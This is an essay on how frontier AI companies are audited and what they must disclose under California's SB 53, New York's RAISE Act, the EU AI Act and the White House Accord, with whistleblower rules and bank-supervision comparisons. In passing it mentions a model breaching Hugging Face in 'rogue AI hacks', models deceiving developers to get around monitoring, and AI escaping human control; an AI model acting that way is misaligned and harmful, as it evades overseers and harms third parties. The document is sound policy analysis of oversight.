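Financial auditors distinguish two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, they mostly ask questions and look for anomalies, then report that they found nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong. For reasonable assurance, they test the underlying records and give a positive opinion that the accounts are fair. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposed four levels for AI companies, running from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checks that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

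Most of METR's reviews were closer to limited assurance, because METR relied heavily on documents and answers that Anthropic supplied. To give reasonable assurance that assessments affect decisions, an auditor would need the full list of decisions and the right to choose a sample from it. Continuous checks would add live access to plans and computing records, which would make it much harder for a company to prepare a flattering file in advance.

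Anthropic has promised to commission a third-party review about once a year of whether it followed the main procedures in its safety policy. The company says the review will cover procedure and not outcomes, so it could confirm that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved a risk report, but not whether they would have refused to approve a worse one. The review would be far more useful if the reviewers also asked that question about even five or six decisions a year.

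The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't make standardised safety claims that outsiders could cleanly verify, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to asking an auditor to certify that a model is safe, but a weaker one to auditing a company's decisions. An auditor can establish what a company planned before an assessment and what it did afterwards without knowing how dangerous the model was. However, a company could pass that audit by following bad advice, so somebody would still have to check the advice.

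## What must companies now show to governments, auditors and the public?

As of December 2026, frontier labs must disclose a good deal about what their risk assessments found, but much less about whether the findings changed anything. The table shows what companies would disclose under each main rule.

| Rule | Status | What the company found | What it decided | Whether the finding affected the decision |
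|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Public summary with each release; confidential summaries about in-house use | Little beyond the release itself | General procedure only |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | General procedure only |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Detailed report to regulators | Explained to regulators | The company's own account, to regulators |
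| White House Accord | Voluntary | Reports to a committee of the company's board | Not covered | Not covered |

### California makes companies keep their own rules

SB 53 applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. This is the law's only requirement about how assessments inform decisions, and a company can meet it by accurately describing its procedure, even if its chief executive ignores every recommendation.

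When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and anything else it did to follow the framework. It can do this in a system card. But the duty begins only with a release, so if a bad test result stops a launch for good, the company doesn't have to publish anything about it. The best evidence that an assessment changed a decision may therefore stay private.

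Companies must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use, either every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" they choose. The public can't get these summaries through a records request. A quarterly summary could arrive after staff have used a risky model for weeks, and the law gives the office no power to stop that use.

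A company that redacts a published document must explain why and keep the full text for five years, which would help a later investigator. Early launch plans and a log of overrides would help more, but the law doesn't require companies to keep them.

Companies can also change the frameworks they have to follow. If a change is material, the company has 30 days to publish the new framework and explain the change. The literal wording lets a company relax a threshold, release a model under the new threshold and publish the change a few weeks later. Under SB 53, Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause, provided it explained why, as it did.

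### Why the Hugging Face breach fell outside the law

A company must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days, or warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But the state said OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

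Under the definition, losing control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring is reportable only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour. A risk is "catastrophic" if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. These limits spare officials many trivial reports, but they also exclude many near misses, which are the least harmful opportunity to find out whether a company acts on warnings.

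Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the breach, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The company wanted the state's rules to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

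California also dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 before the bill passed. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) includes a version that would have required large developers to get a yearly independent audit from 2030. The auditor would have checked whether the company had substantially followed its own safety protocol and sent a summary to the attorney general. Although the audit was about compliance, it would have been a real gain, because an auditor checking a rule such as "hold the model until the safeguards are ready" would have had to look at actual decisions.

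*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends the general approach of California's SB 53, in which companies design their own precautions and the government gets the means to check them. It calls the law a critical first step whose purpose is to produce evidence for later policy. But it also recommends that the state strengthen outside assessment and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, the two areas where the state must currently rely most on what companies tell it.

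### New York removed the rule that would have tied findings to launches

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a company from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company whose own assessment found such a risk would have broken the law by launching the model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law.

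The ban would have discouraged staff from writing down an unwelcome conclusion, the same drawback Holden Karnofsky saw in Anthropic's old promise to pause. But without the ban, a New York company can publish a worrying assessment, launch anyway and still comply with the law.

From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish their frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has happened. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will oversee these developers and publish a yearly report.

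Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law too, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Congress could override all of these state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The Trump administration has proposed a national policy, but AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists it as not enacted, based on a copy collected in July. In November, Ziosi was still writing about how to implement SB 53, so the state laws seem to stand for now.

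### What the EU's AI Office receives

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. The duties began in August 2025, though makers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the act, mainly the rules for AI in high-risk settings such as hiring rather than these duties.

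A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show that it complies by other means.

Companies that follow the safety chapter send their framework to the AI Office, a department of the Commission. They also send a report on each model, normally by the time they put it on the European market. In this report, the company has to:

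- justify accepting the risk that remains after its safeguards
- describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- explain how it decided to go ahead, including whether input from outsiders, such as independent evaluators, informed the decision.

The last item comes closer than anything in the American laws to making a company show whether an assessment had any effect. The chapter also commits a company to go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, by criteria it sets itself. But the company writes the explanation itself, probably after the decision is settled, and doesn't have to attach the plan it had before the tests, so it could describe a careful process that in practice never changed anything.

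The public sees much less than officials do. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they can leave out sensitive material. Officials receive the full versions and must protect any trade secrets in them.

The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers. An official who doubted a company's account of a launch could ask for earlier drafts of the plan, and the company would risk a fine by fabricating them.

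Three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 18 hours' revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 fully covers, and much less for the leading labs.

### What the White House Accord promises

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive reports from the other three layers.

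The companies set dates for this on 3 December, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. Each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have the board committee review their compliance by the same day, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

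An auditor could start work a month before the company has settled the standards to audit, and the committee could meet before the auditor has found anything. Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline to finish. A tight first deadline may still be useful, because a company that has hired an auditor will find it awkward to leave that auditor without work.

The auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). That clause doesn't specify which files the auditor may read or whom they may interview, so this will presumably depend on each contract. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and nobody is required to show them to the government or the public.

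The task is also narrower than it sounds. An auditor who checked only whether detection worked might have been satisfied with OpenAI's alert of June 2026, even though the evaluation continued after it. The accord does tell the internal team and the board committee to make sure that someone fixes the problems, so a good auditor could reasonably treat an ignored alert as a failure. The wording would be harder to apply to a chief executive who launches a model against the risk staff's advice while every monitor is working.

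A company that falls short of the accord faces no set penalty. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Trump called it "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing", while Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start". The accord leaves room for later laws.

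A company can already give the promises legal force by writing the outside audit into the framework it publishes under SB 53. California could then penalise it for skipping the audit. A company that signed the accord intending to keep it would lose little by doing this.

The administration's task force may add more requirements. When it began work in October, it warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. One of its leaders is building a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force has until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology, but it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

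A June 2026 order also set up a voluntary 30-day window in which companies can give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities. The order gave the government no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). But the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 that same month, so officials could still restrict a model after launch even if the company had submitted it for voluntary review.

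### Which employees can safely speak up?

Employees often know whether an assessment changed anything. SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a problem. They may report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law on frameworks and disclosure.

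If the company punishes such an employee and the case goes to court, the employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This demanding standard should help employees when companies claim, as they often do, that they fired somebody for another reason.

SB 53 also lets risk staff report concerns without going through their managers. Large companies must have an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors, except those accused in the report. A junior analyst like the one at Credit Suisse would no longer need a supervisor to pass on a warning.

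The main gap in the whistleblower protections is who they cover. According to CalMatters' record, an earlier version of the bill protected "an employee", which lawmakers changed to "a covered employee". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late amendments for narrowing eligibility. The protections may not cover an engineer who trains models and notices that managers have skipped a review.

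California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer if they report a violation of law to the authorities. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, so breaking the framework is now such a violation. The protection therefore depends on how much the company promised. If a framework commits the company only to "consider" a pause, an employee would have little basis to report it for failing to pause. SB 53 also doesn't list journalists or outside safety researchers among those staff may tell.

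The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of reports from covered employees. Even the number of reports would be informative, although a low number, like a file with no dissents, could mean either that employees had few concerns or that they didn't raise them.

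### The complaint against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, made the best-known accusation that a lab broke its own framework under SB 53. In September 2026, it alleged that OpenAI had done so at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, says the company will place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The system cards for its next three major releases, ending with Astra, gave no tiers. OpenAI had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says this framework does not assess loss of control.

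OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied, and said the newer document explains how its practices line up with the law.

On the reported facts, the complaint looks fairly strong. SB 53 requires a company to summarise the results of the assessments its framework calls for, so OpenAI seems to have either not assigned the tiers or not reported them. Its best defence is probably that the Preparedness results were an adequate summary. That is more plausible for hacking, where OpenAI publicly rated Astra Critical, than for loss of control.

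Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and it is unclear whether he has taken up the complaint. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, less than the lowest estimate of the computing costs of its investigation into the Hugging Face breach. A finding against the company would probably hurt its reputation more than its finances.

The complaint also shows that outsiders can use public documents to enforce a promise to publish ratings, because anyone can notice when one is missing. If OpenAI had published all 12 ratings for the three models but ignored them all, the Midas Project would have had much less to complain about. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". The legally safest framework for a company is therefore one that promises very little.

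### Bank examiners can read the internal papers

American bank examiners can read a bank's internal risk reports and board papers as well as what it publishes, and they can question its staff, under oath if necessary. Some examiners work at the largest banks all year. An examiner with the same powers at OpenAI could have read the employees' emails about poor monitoring months before the breach and asked the executives what they had done in response.

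No current arrangement gives outside examiners both daily access inside an AI company and the legal power to demand information. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, but the AI Act doesn't provide for examiners who stay inside a company. METR's staff at Anthropic have something closer to daily access, but Anthropic grants it, and no law requires the company to answer their questions.

Supervisors' access to a company hasn't always prevented its failure, as Silicon Valley Bank showed. Switzerland's regulator, FINMA, carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022 and listed 382 points that needed action, but the bank could keep operating while it worked through them. A rival still had to rescue it in 2023. An AI regulator that could only list problems would have the same difficulty.

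People tend to investigate the failures, though, and supervision seems to do some good on average. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors, with banks of similar size in districts with bigger competitors. The closely watched banks held safer loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less. The comparison is indirect, but it is better evidence than a list of failures.

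Examiners of AI companies would at first have a harder job than bank examiners, who can compare a loan portfolio with decades of past defaults, because AI models have no comparable record. But they could, like an outside auditor, check whether a lab followed its own risk staff's advice.

Letting examiners into AI companies would not necessarily tell the public much. American banks' examination reports and ratings are confidential by law, and the public usually learns what examiners knew only after a bank fails.
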